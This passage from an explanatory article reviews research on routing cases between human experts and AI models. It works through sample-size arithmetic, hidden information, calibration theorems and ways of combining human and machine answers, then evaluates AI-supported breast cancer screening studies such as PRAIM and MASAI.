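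They tested the method on sentences from biomedical journals that five real crowd workers had labelled, and hid the payoffs of answers the workers hadn't given. A right answer earned 1, and each use of a human incurred a charge. Judging by the charges, the test set had about 300 sentences.

| Charge per human answer | Humans alone | Machine alone | Joint routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 250.3 |
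| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 237.5 |
| 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 239.7 |
| 0.3 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 230.3 |

With free human answers, routing did no better than the humans alone, so its benefit here was saving human time. Gao and colleagues chose the charge of 0.05 for their main result because it shows complementarity, but routing's lead of 2.2 is smaller than the ±4.2 they report on the humans' score. Its lead of 8.5 over the machine at a charge of 0.1 is more convincing.

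The first condition often fails because people act on information that nobody records. Gao and Yin show how this can mislead a router with a small example, put here in terms of patients. Two kinds of patient look identical in the records and are equally common. Treating the first kind brings a benefit of 2, leaving the second kind untreated brings a benefit of 1, and the wrong choice brings nothing. A doctor who notices signs at the bedside chooses correctly 80% of the time, so her patients' average benefit is 0.8 × (2 + 1)/2 = 1.2. A machine that treated everyone would achieve 1.0. But 80% of the patients she treated were of the first kind, so the average recorded benefit of treatment is 1.6. A router that expects the same average from treating everyone assigns the patients to the machine, which lowers their average benefit from 1.2 to 1.0.

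Their method sets a limit, called Γ (gamma), on how far unrecorded information could have shifted the odds of the doctor's choice. It then judges the machine by the worst result within this limit. In the example, Γ is 4, the worst result for treating everyone is 1.0, and the patients stay with the doctor.

Somebody has to choose Γ, using knowledge of the field or other data. If Γ is too low, misleading records still affect the router, and if it is too high, the router is needlessly cautious. In tests on loan applications and stroke patients, the method did best when Γ matched the true value, which Gao and Yin knew because they had simulated the decision-makers. In a test with the five real crowd workers' labels, the method did best over a wide range of Γ, but Gao and Yin had made the records misleading by deleting some of the outcomes.

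### How many human answers are enough?

Suppose that on one kind of film the network is right 85% of the time and the radiologist 90%. A hospital that wants to detect this difference reliably can use a standard formula for the number of cases it needs from each:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the two are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. The middle bracket measures how much single right-or-wrong results vary. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, small gaps are very expensive:

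| Accuracies to tell apart | Cases needed per source |
|---|---|
| 60% and 85% | about 50 |
| 98% and 90% | about 130 |
| 85% and 90% | about 680 |
| 87.5% and 90% | about 2,500 |

The first two rows are the unusual and routine films from the original example, so a hospital could learn that division of labour fairly quickly. But if one kind of film makes up only 2% of the total, the hospital has to collect 34,000 films to get 680 of that kind. With six radiologists, it needs about 4,100 human readings of that kind.

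The formula assumes that the two readers see different films. If both read the same films, fewer are needed when their errors overlap. About 155 films are enough if the radiologist is wrong only where the network is wrong too, but the number is still around 690 if their errors are independent.

However, a router only has to pick a source, not prove that it is better. If one source is 85% accurate on a kind of film and the other is 90% accurate, picking the worse one lowers accuracy on those films by 5 percentage points. With 100 films from each source, the worse one scores higher about one time in seven, for an expected loss of 0.7 points. With 30 films from each, it scores higher about 28% of the time, for an expected loss of 1.4 points. A trained router can also use evidence from similar kinds of film, if the similarities it relies on are real.

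### Getting by with fewer answers

Choosing which cases to ask about can save human effort. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, propose an algorithm that keeps a set of candidate rules for when the human errs. It finds cases on which the candidates disagree, gets the human's answers to some of them, drops every rule that those answers contradict, and repeats. Suppose films could be ranked on a scale from 0 to 1, and a radiologist erred on every film above some unknown point. Asking about a film in the middle of the remaining range would halve that range each time, so seven answers would locate the point to within 1% of the scale.

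In the paper's guarantees, the number of human answers needed to bring the team's error down to ε grows like log(1/ε) for the algorithm and like (1/ε²) log(1/ε) for randomly chosen cases. Going from 10% error to 1% therefore doubles the first number and multiplies the second by 200. But the comparison favors the algorithm, because its guarantee assumes that some classifier and router together make no errors and that the features fully determine whether the human is right. Under those assumptions, random sampling would also need far fewer answers, growing like (1/ε) log(1/ε), so the same reduction in error would multiply the number by 20. In the paper's test, the algorithm reached a similar error with fewer human answers than ordinary training, but the data were synthetic and the simulated human was always right below 0.3 on the scale and always wrong above it.

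A simpler way to reduce the number of human answers needed is to train in stages, classifier first, because the classifier can also learn from cases that no person has answered. On CIFAR-10, with a simulated expert, Charusaie and colleagues found that this beat joint training when human answers were scarce. Joint training did better in Mozannar and Sontag's test with 2,000 photographs, but every photograph in that test had an expert answer. Leitão and colleagues also favour training in stages, because a classifier that specialises in the cases it keeps can't take over the others when the analysts are away.

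Another approach is to infer the missing answers. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, train one model that takes a few of a person's past answers, together with the true ones, and predicts whether that person would be right on a new image. They use its predictions to fill in the missing answers, then train the router on them. With 100 real answers from each expert, the experts and classifier together scored 89.1% on CIFAR-10, against 76.3% for the classifier alone. This was close to the score with a router trained on every expert's full set of answers. Bary and colleagues describe an earlier method by Nguyen and colleagues that infers missing answers with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the answers and refitting the model. According to Ramgolam and colleagues, Nguyen's method works better with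 inconsistent experts but needs more data and doesn't work for people who were absent from training.

The model from Ramgolam and colleagues can route cases to newcomers because it only needs examples of their work. They gave the router 50 answered images from each person. Half of the ten experts in the final test were new to the system, and the researchers report that the strong results held for them too. On pictures of traffic signs, where the label-generating model had trained on 86 answers per expert, the human-machine team reached 92.9%, against 74.8% for the classifier alone.

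The choice of experts explains why these numbers look so different from the 680 cases above. All ten experts were simulated, and on CIFAR-10 each was perfect on eight kinds of object and always wrong on the other two. One example of each kind is enough to show where such an expert is right and wrong. A real radiologist who is right 85% of the time on one kind of film and 90% on another gives much weaker evidence with each answer. Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a clean starting set, in which each expert is consistently right or consistently wrong on each type of image.

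The size of the gain also depended on the test setup. The researchers deliberately used a weak classifier, because a modern one would be nearly perfect on these photographs and leave few to pass to the experts. When they made the experts perfect on only two kinds of object instead of eight, the main version of the system scored 3.6 points below the classifier alone.

Many published gains rest on experts like these. Mozannar and Sontag's chest X-ray test used a simulated radiologist whose accuracy depended on whether medical support devices were visible in the film, a pattern that a router can find in the image. A simulation can show that a method will find such a pattern if it exists, but it can't show that real radiologists err in ways a router can predict from the film. The results with real people are more modest. Routing the biomedical sentences gained nothing until asking a human carried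 a penalty, and in the earlier comparison on real human answers, plain abstaining often performed best.

### Few records, more errors

A router is more likely to choose the wrong reader for a group of patients with few records. Suppose a hospital has records of 700 films per reader from one group and 30 from another, and in both groups the radiologist is right 90% of the time and the network 85%. The chance that the network looks more accurate in the records is below 1% for the larger group and about 28% for the smaller one. If the router then sends the smaller group's films to the network, accuracy for that group falls from 90% to 85%. The mistake can last, because the radiologist no longer reads those films and the hospital collects no new evidence about how well she would do.

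A router also needs enough data on each member of staff. If a part-time radiologist has only 30 recorded readings, a few lucky or unlucky answers may lead the router to send them far too many films of one kind or none at all.

Deferral can also widen gaps unrelated to the number of records. Leitão and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Jones and colleagues, which found that letting a classifier decline cases without attention to fairness can worsen existing bias. Comparing confidences also worsened bias in the test on offensive tweets described earlier.

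But a router can also reduce unfairness by keeping cases away from whichever person or machine treats a group badly. Madras and colleagues built this into learning to defer from the start, by adding a penalty to the training loss when error rates differ between groups. Keswani and colleagues narrowed the accuracy gap from 21 points to 16 by matching moderators to dialects, though again with simulated people.

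A penalty of this kind also needs data on which group each case belongs to, which some organisations may not collect or may not be allowed to collect. It also needs a usable estimate of each group's error rate. For a reader who is right 90% of the time, an estimate from 30 films has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, more than twice the difference between the two readers.

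## What can a router not learn, however much data it has?

More records would ease most of the difficulties described so far, but they can't help when a person's advantage comes from information the records leave out. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of doctors assessing bleeding in the gut. Some consider whether the patient uses blood thinners, which the standard nine-item risk score omits. A router that works from those nine items must choose between doctor and machine before the doctor has said anything, so it can't take blood thinners into account.

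### Beating the best possible model

Suppose that 60% of the films that look the same to the network show no pneumonia. The best possible model of the image answers "no pneumonia" every time and is right on 60%. A radiologist who sees only the same image can't tell which films belong to the other 40%. If she answers "no pneumonia" on a share *a* of all these films, she is right on 0.6*a* + 0.4(1 − *a*), which is never more than 60%. If she is right on 85%, she must be using something outside the image.

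*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis on this point. Real networks can fall short of the best possible model. A network may miss patterns that a radiologist sees in the same pixels, and a router can learn where that happens. Better networks and more training data should gradually remove this advantage, but an advantage from hidden information will remain.

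### How finely must the router sort cases?

Even without hidden information, a router can be well calibrated and still choose badly. The router that Nalisnick and colleagues analyse scores each case by estimating the probability that the human is right, and defers to the human when the score is higher than the machine's confidence. In effect, it sorts cases into groups and gives every case in a group the same score. It is calibrated if each group's score equals the human's actual accuracy on that group.

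By their Theorem 4.1, such a router makes as few errors as the recorded features allow if and only if, exact ties aside, no group mixes cases on which the human is more likely to be right with cases on which the machine is. This is because all cases in a group have the same score and machine confidence, so the router sends them all to the same place. If the human is better on every case in the group, her average probability of being right is also above the machine's confidence, and deferring to her is right for all of them. In a mixed group, any decision is wrong for some of the cases, and for each of those it raises the chance of an error by the difference between the human's and the machine's probabilities of being right.

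In the earlier table, the network was 60% confident on both films 2 and 3, but the radiologist had an 85% chance of being right on film 2 and only 50% on film 3. Suppose a router puts equal numbers of these two kinds of film in one mixed group. It estimates her accuracy on the group at 67.5%, which is perfectly calibrated, and sends her every film because that is higher than the network's 60%. This loses 10 points of accuracy on films like film 3.

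A router can choose correctly even when its scores are somewhat off. But the more specialised a person's skill is, the more intricate the boundary between her cases and the machine's, and the router's groups have to match that boundary.

The theorem also implies that engineers should give the router the machine's output as an input, so that cases with different machine confidence never share a group. Madras and colleagues did this in 2018, but most later designs estimate the human's accuracy from the case's features alone. Nalisnick and colleagues expect this omission to matter less when the router and the classifier share most of one network.

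### What hidden information costs

Suppose the machine is right on 80% of a large set of cases that look alike in the records. The human is right on 95% of one half and 55% of the other, and only she can see the fact that determines which half a case belongs to. Her average is 75%, so the best router using only the records sends every case to the machine, and the team scores 80%. A router with access to that fact would send her the first half and leave the second with the machine, and the team would score (95 + 80)/2 = 87.5%.

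No amount of data closes this 7.5-point gap. With a million past cases instead of a thousand, the router would estimate her 75% average more precisely, but it would still never defer. Every record can be accurate here, whereas in the problem Gao and Yin studied, hidden information made the records misleading.

The size of the loss depends on whether the hidden fact changes who is better:

| Human's accuracy on the two halves | Human's average | Best router without the hidden fact | Router with the hidden fact |
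|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 55% | 75% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 95% and 75% | 85% | 85% | 87.5% |
| 95% and 85% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 75% and 55% | 65% | 80% | 80% |

In the last two rows, the same party is better on both halves, so the router loses nothing by lacking data on which half a case belongs to. Corollary 4.2 in Nalisnick and colleagues' paper covers the general case. The best a router can do is compare the machine's confidence with the human's accuracy, averaged over the facts hidden from the router. It matches a router that has those facts only if, among cases that look alike without them, the human's accuracy always stays on the same side of the machine's confidence.

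### Would a good enough router make the human unnecessary?

Nalisnick and colleagues themselves raise the objection that a router that has to follow a radiologist's expertise this closely could perhaps do her job. As her distinctions become finer, they write, the router has to learn more of them, which may make her involvement unnecessary. If delegation required a full account of how every member of the team behaves, one could let the delegation system make the predictions and disband the team.

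The objection holds for a router that can predict the radiologist's answers, but a router only has to predict whether they will be right. Suppose the hidden fact in the example is whether she has spoken to the patient, and that she speaks to sick and healthy patients equally often. If a clerk ticks a box for each patient she has spoken to, the router can use it to raise the team's score from 80% to 87.5%. But the box doesn't record what the patient told her, so it can't help a model read the films, and without her the score would fall back to 80%.

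The box still helps if the clerk sometimes fills it in wrongly. If the clerk is right for 90% of patients in each half, the team scores 85.5%. The box stops helping only when the clerk is right for 62.5% of patients or fewer, because the radiologist is then no more accurate than the machine on the ticked cases.

A harder version of the objection is that anyone who can record the hidden information for the router could also give it to the classifier. The hospital probably should do this with a list of medicines, and part of the human's advantage would then disappear. A conversation is different because ticking a box takes a second, while writing down everything in the conversation that might matter would take far longer and would probably still miss something. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest gathering hidden information gradually, and only for cases near the boundary between the human's share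 and the machine's, where it is most likely to change the decision.

### Following whoever is more confident

Another way to use what the human knows is to ask her how sure she is. In the example, she would report 95% confidence on one half and 55% on the other, while the machine would report 80% throughout. Following the more confident party would give 87.5% accuracy. But this rule sometimes fails, even when everyone's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

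Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider two or more calibrated participants, human or machine, who each state a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". A fixed rule combines their probabilities into one answer and is judged by the share of answers it gets right. A rule is *reliable* if it is never less accurate than the worst participant, whatever the mix of cases, which is a much weaker requirement than complementarity.

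Every reliable rule provably follows the same participant in all cases, except when another participant is completely certain. When the participant it follows gives a probability of exactly 50%, the rule may answer either way, as long as it always gives the same answer. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident participant can therefore each do worse than every participant.

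A small case, built in the same way as their proof, shows how this can happen. Two readers look at ten films:

| Films | Truth | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | More confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia, 78% sure | Pneumonia, 100% sure | Right |
| 2 | Healthy | Pneumonia, 78% sure | Healthy, 67% sure | Wrong |
| 1 | Pneumonia | Pneumonia, 100% sure | Healthy, 67% sure | Right |

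On the first ten films, reader 1 gets eight right, reader 2 gets nine, and the rule gets eight. If the two readers swap roles on ten more films, each gets 17 of the 20 right, while the rule gets only 16.

Both readers are calibrated. In the table, reader 1 says "pneumonia" with 78% confidence on nine films and is right on seven. The two she gets wrong are the only two of the nine on which reader 2 disagrees with her. Her 78% is correct as an average over the nine films, but it is a poor guide to her accuracy when the readers disagree, which is the only time the rule is needed.

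Whenever one reader was 78% sure of pneumonia and the other was 67% sure the patient was healthy, the patient was healthy. Anyone with records of both readers' answers to the same films could spot this pattern, and a rule that learned it would get all 20 films right. Peng and colleagues name two ways to get around their theorem. One is to learn from such joint records, as learning to defer does. The other is to use participants whose errors are independent, but nobody can guarantee that for a human and a machine looking at the same case.

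The exception for certainty suggests a simple division of labour in which one party makes the decisions and the other overrules it only when completely certain. Peng and colleagues give the example of automated line calls in tennis. If a calibrated system is 100% sure, it is right regardless of what anyone else thinks, but at 95% confidence it might be wrong on exactly the cases where the other party disagrees. Few classifiers can offer complete certainty outside narrow tasks such as judging where a ball landed.

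This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that averaging or voting usually fails. It also depends on measuring success by the number of right answers. If people score the stated probabilities by squared error instead, averaging is never worse than the worst participant. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to tasks with more than two classes.

### Using both answers

A router always discards one party's information. Pugnana and colleagues show how much accuracy this can lose, using an example with four equally common classes, which can be thought of as four illnesses. Two yes-or-no clues together identify the illness. The machine gets the first clue from the patient's vital signs, and the doctor gets the second from the patient's account. Each narrows the possibilities to two and then has to guess, so each is right half the time. However the router assigns patients,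 the team is right on 50% of them. Even an oracle router, which always picks whoever has guessed correctly if either has, would reach only 75% if both guess at random. A model that receives both clues is right every time.

The doctor doesn't have to say what she heard. She always guesses one of the two illnesses that fit the second clue, so even a wrong guess reveals that clue. Only one illness fits both that clue and the machine's. An answer that is wrong half the time can therefore be very useful to a system that doesn't have to accept it as it stands.

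Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, offer a general method for combining a human's answer with a machine's probabilities. It needs the machine's calibrated probability for each class and the human's *confusion matrix*, a table of how often she gives each answer for each true class. When she gives an answer, the method uses Bayes' rule:

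combined probability of a class ∝ machine's probability of the class × probability that she gives this answer when the class is true

The symbol ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. In one of their examples, a person looked at a distorted photograph of a bear and said "dog". The network gave "bear" a calibrated probability of 78%, and combining the two answers still made "bear" the most likely label, at 74%.

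They tested the method on two sets of photographs that online workers had labelled:

| Photographs | Machine's error | Human's error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of object | 6.10% | 4.62% | 2.85% |
| Sixteen kinds, distorted | 11.1% | 9.99% | 6.62% |

The combination beat both the human and the machine, although the machine was the weaker of the two on each set. Kerrigan and colleagues also report that as few as ten labelled examples can be enough to fit the method, far fewer than most routers need. However, the method needs a person to label every photograph, whereas a router needs human answers for only some.

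### When a bare answer is not enough

With only two classes, the method has less to offer. Suppose that the network gives "no pneumonia" a probability *p* above one half, and that the radiologist is right with probability *h*, whichever answer is true. If she says "pneumonia", the combination sides with her when

(1 − *p*) × *h* > *p* × (1 − *h*)

which simplifies to *h* > *p*. That is the routing rule again. The combination gives the same answers as a router with the same two estimates, but the radiologist has to read every film. To be more accurate than routing, it needs more than two classes, a human whose accuracy differs between the classes, or more information from her than a bare answer.

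In the earlier example, the machine is right 80% of the time and the human 75% on average. If the cases have two classes and her accuracy is the same for both, her answer alone never outweighs the machine's, so combining their answers leaves the team at 80%. If she also said which half a case belonged to, the team would use her answer on the half where she is 95% right and the machine's on the other half, and would reach 87.5%.

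Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a method that receives only the human's answer generally can't preserve the distinctions she makes between cases, because a single answer doesn't show how sure she was. They suggest collecting several answers per case, which would show how often she hesitates. Asking for her confidence would be more direct, but Kerrigan and colleagues left it out because people struggle to judge their own confidence accurately and asking takes time.

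Pugnana and colleagues' experiment on about 4,400 chest X-rays is consistent with this. At least three doctors had checked each film for four conditions, and the task was to say whether the patient was free of all four. When a simulated expert, drawn from the doctors' votes, gave only a yes-or-no answer, combining did no better than deferring. When the system received the share of doctors who had reported each condition, combining beat deferring by up to about 5%. That comparison favors combining, because the shares pool several doctors' opinions while the deferring system got one simulated answer. The largest gain also came when the system consulted the expert on 90% of the films, which saves little human time.

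The system in that experiment still has to decide when to ask the human. Pugnana and colleagues prove that the best policy is to compare the machine's expected loss on its own with its expected loss once it has the human's answer, and to use the available human time on the cases where the difference is largest. This is still routing, because the system must choose before it receives the answer, but asking can now be worthwhile even when the human is no better than the machine.

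### Counting the same evidence twice

Kerrigan and colleagues' formula assumes that the human's answer and the machine's output are independent once the true class is fixed. For example, an X-ray that misleads the network must be no more likely to mislead the radiologist than any other X-ray of the same class. They doubt that this assumption ever holds exactly, but defend it as simple and widely used. They also note that such a model can still pick the best class when the assumption fails, and report that the dependence in their two sets of photographs was fairly weak.

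When the assumption fails badly, the formula counts the same evidence twice. Suppose the network is the best possible model of the image and gives a film a 60% chance of being healthy. Suppose also that the radiologist sees only the image, and that over all films she correctly identifies 85% of the healthy ones and 85% of those showing pneumonia. If she says "healthy", the formula raises the probability to 0.51/(0.51 + 0.06), or 89%. The true probability is still 60%, because the network had already used all the information in the image. If she says "pneumonia", the formula puts the chance of pneumonia at 79% and reverses the network's prediction, although the true chance is still only 40%.

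Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the network is the best possible model of the features it shares with an informative human. Improving the network can therefore make the combination worse. They checked this on the distorted photographs by making the network's probabilities sharper or flatter, which changed its calibration. The best-calibrated version never produced the best combination.

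They then used photographs of skin lesions and simulated people who received different information. When the simulated person used the same image model as the machine, the combination was most accurate with the worst-calibrated version of the model. When the person saw only the patient's age and sex and the position of the lesion, the combination was most accurate with the best-calibrated version. Hidden information limits a router but helps this kind of combination, because two parties with different information are less likely to repeat each other's evidence. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore call combination the more natural choice when the human knows much that the machine doesn't.

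These tests compare versions of the network to find the best partner, so they don't show that shared evidence eliminates the benefit of combining human and machine judgments. Kerrigan and colleagues found gains from combining them on the distorted photographs, even though the people saw the same images as the network. The skin-lesion test supports the theory less strongly than a test on real doctors would, because its designers chose what each simulated person could see.

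### Correcting an answer before using it

Sometimes a person's or a model's answers are wrong in a regular way. For numerical predictions, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, imagine a weather model that follows daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Suppose its forecasts are 3 degrees too high on average, with random errors that have a mean square of 1. Its mean squared error is then 3² + 1 = 10. If the machine's own forecasts have a mean squared error of 4, an ordinary router will never consult the weather model. But subtracting 3 degrees from each forecast reduces the weather model's mean squared error to 1, so consulting it is worthwhile for any fee below 3.

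The system can learn the correction only by buying forecasts, but the early corrected forecasts are poor. This makes the weather model look like a bad purchase, and the system may stop buying before the correction is any good. Montreuil and colleagues deal with this by estimating how much of the error could come from an unfinished correction, and by favouring experts whose corrected answers might still turn out to be good. They prove that, under assumptions about how errors depend on the recorded features, the average extra loss per decision shrinks towards zero as the system makes more decisions. The extra loss is measured against an ideal system that knows the best corrections from the start but must also choose an expert before seeing the answer.

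On four streams of test data, the method had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. It relies on learning the true outcome after every decision, whether or not it consulted an expert. Weather forecasters get that feedback the next day, but a hospital that reads chest X-rays may wait months for it or never get it.

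## Has routing worked in cancer screening?

Breast screening provides feedback that a chest X-ray department often lacks, although some of it arrives late. If a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) looks suspicious, doctors recall the woman for more tests, and a biopsy can settle whether she has cancer. If it looks normal, she returns about two years later, and a cancer that everybody overlooked has often become apparent by then. Screening programmes are also so large that researchers have been able to test ways of dividing the reading on hundreds of thousands of women.

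Many programmes use *double reading*, in which two radiologists read every mammogram independently. In Germany, if either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference of at least three radiologists decides whether to recall the woman. Only about 6 in 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer, so most of the work is confirming that healthy women are healthy. A reader's *sensitivity* is the share of cancers the reader finds, and *specificity* is the share of healthy women the reader clears.

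### Two cut-offs on one score

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a rule they call decision referral. An AI scores each mammogram from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks. Below a lower cut-off the AI answers "normal", above an upper cut-off it answers "suspicious", and a radiologist gets everything in between. They applied the rule retrospectively to mammograms that German radiologists had read between 2007 and 2020. These are the results for 82,851 mammograms from two screening sites that had supplied no images for building the AI:

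| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly cleared by the AI, unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | none |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Both, main cut-offs | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Both, more automation | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Both, less automation | 91.8% | 92.6% | 44.5% |

The AI alone was worse than the radiologist on both measures, but with the main cut-offs the two together did better than the radiologist on both. Among 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer, the radiologist would find about 52 cancers and raise about 656 false alarms, while the pair would find about 54 and raise about 567. The pair does better because the AI decides only the cases where it is confident. Its AUROC was 0.951 on all the mammograms and 0.982 on the ones it decided.

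Leibig and colleagues considered human accuracy only when they chose this rule's cut-offs. They calculated the combined sensitivity and specificity of the AI and radiologist for various pairs of cut-offs on a separate set of mammograms, and picked a pair that did well on both. After that, the rule uses only the AI's score. It reflects how good radiologists are on average, but not who is reading today or what that person tends to miss.

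The simulation had other limits. It assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer from the AI. It also compared the pair with a single radiologist, before the second reading and the consensus conference. The records included only cancers that screening had found, so double reading had a sensitivity of 100% by construction, and the simulation could not count any cancer that the AI might have caught after both radiologists missed it. Vara, the Berlin company that developed the AI, funded the study.

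### Learning where clinicians do better

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system that Google researchers and their partners published in 2023, compares the AI with clinicians more directly. It works with an existing AI model and doesn't use the images themselves. For each past case, it needs only the model's score, the clinicians' opinion and whether the patient had the disease.

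CoDoC uses these records to estimate how the AI's answers compare with the clinicians' at each level of the score. Few past cases have exactly the same score, so it also draws on cases with similar scores. Suppose that on mammograms scoring near 0.1 the AI was right 99.9% of the time and clinicians 97%, while on those scoring near 0.5 the AI was right 80% of the time and clinicians 92%. CoDoC would let the AI decide the first kind and defer the second to clinicians. If a missed cancer counts for more than a false alarm, CoDoC compares weighted errors instead of plain accuracy.

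CoDoC uses learning to defer with a very simple model of human error, whose only input is the machine's score. This corrects one fault of plain abstention, because CoDoC can defer a case on which the AI is confident if clinicians have done even better at that score. But it can't distinguish two mammograms that have the same score and need different readers, like films 2 and 3 in the earlier table.

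CoDoC's designers tested it on records from the British screening programme, where the human side was the full routine of two readers and an arbitrator. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than that routine at the same rate of missed cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In a second test, on X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of five commercial AI systems, again with no more missed cases, so the benefit depends on which AI system it is paired with.

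Like Leibig and colleagues, the CoDoC team used opinions that clinicians had formed while reading every case. In practice, clinicians would receive only the deferred cases, and their accuracy on those might change.

### What radiologists did in Germany

In PRAIM, the largest of the prospective studies described here, 12 German screening sites used Vara's software. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report on 463,094 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023, of whom 461,818 entered the final analysis. The software applied two cut-offs, as in decision referral, but radiologists still read every mammogram. It tagged those with the lowest scores "normal". If a radiologist cleared a mammogram with one of the highest scores, the software showed an alert with the suspicious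 area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject the alert. It showed no prediction for mammograms with scores in between.

Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to open it in the AI viewer, and the AI group consists of the 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist opened there. The study is therefore observational, and the groups differed from the start because some radiologists preferred to open mammograms tagged as normal in the AI viewer and other mammograms in their usual one. As a result, cancers were more common among women whose mammograms were read without AI.

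| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | 8% more |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | 17.6% more |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | 16% more |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | 2.5% fewer |

The adjustment gives most weight to mammograms that could easily have ended up in either group, given their readers and the AI's prediction. More than half of the reported 17.6% gain in detection depends on this adjustment, as does the finding that recalls didn't rise. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 5.7% to 30.8%.

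Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment in several ways, including replacing the AI with a sham intervention that should have had no effect. They found a difference of 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the interval runs from −9.9% to +11.6%, so a bias of several percent is still possible. An observational study can show how radiologists use a tool in ordinary work across many sites and machines, but it can't rule out that an unrecorded factor influenced which women got the AI.

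Of the additional 1.0 cancers per 1,000, about 0.6 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that in some women never becomes dangerous. Invasive cancers increased by about 0.4 per 1,000, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Finding more cancer at screening therefore does not prove a benefit, because some of it might never have caused harm.

### What would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" mammograms

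PRAIM tested assistance, since a radiologist could still overrule the AI on every mammogram. To estimate the effect of routing, Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as though nobody had read the 56.7% of mammograms that the AI classed as normal. In this hypothetical scenario, detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls were 15.0% lower.

The recalculation assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining mammograms exactly as they did. It also subtracts the cancers that radiologists found among the tagged mammograms from the AI group's total, since nobody would have read those mammograms. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group, or about 13 per 100,000. In the control group, where they could not see the tags, they found 25 among 107,164 tagged mammograms, or about 23 per 100,000. The numbers are small and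 the groups weren't randomised, but the gap suggests that seeing the tag may have made radiologists less likely to find a cancer. If so, the control group gives the better estimate of the share of cancers that would be missed if nobody read these mammograms, which is 25 of the 1,202 that standard reading found, or about 2%.

In the same records, reading those 107,164 mammograms to find the 25 cancers led to 5,454 consensus conferences and 1,162 recalls. As a result, 1,137 women without a cancer diagnosis had to come back for tests, about 45 for each cancer found. Cancers that the AI and the radiologists both missed don't affect this comparison, because nobody would have found them either way. The AI makes far fewer errors than the radiologists on this group of mammograms, but a health service that considers one missed cancer worse than 45 needless recalls could still reasonably pay people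 to read these mammograms.

### A randomised trial in Sweden

A better test of benefit is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening but before the next one is due. If screening finds dangerous tumours earlier, this number should fall. The Swedish MASAI trial was designed to measure it. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard double reading.

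In the AI group, the machine's score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, the highest score. The AI also marked suspicious areas. A radiologist read every mammogram, and the rule didn't account for how likely the radiologist was to be right.

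| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from an earlier analysis of the trial. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises that analysis and also reports a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload.

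The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the standard group, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues set out to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new method is worse by at most a margin fixed in advance, here 20%. The upper limit of 1.18 is just within that margin. The trial therefore makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely, but it doesn't show that AI reduced them. Interval cancers are so rare that the confidence interval is wide even with 106,000 women.

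The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it is partly a result of how sensitivity is calculated. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. For the AI group this is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity from about 74% to 78%, even if every one of them had been harmless. The European panel thinks most of them were not harmless, because most were small but invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes.

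Randomisation deals with PRAIM's main weakness, since neither the women nor the radiologists chose which group each woman was in. But women in the AI group got both the triage and the marked areas, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

### Leaving two thirds of the images unread

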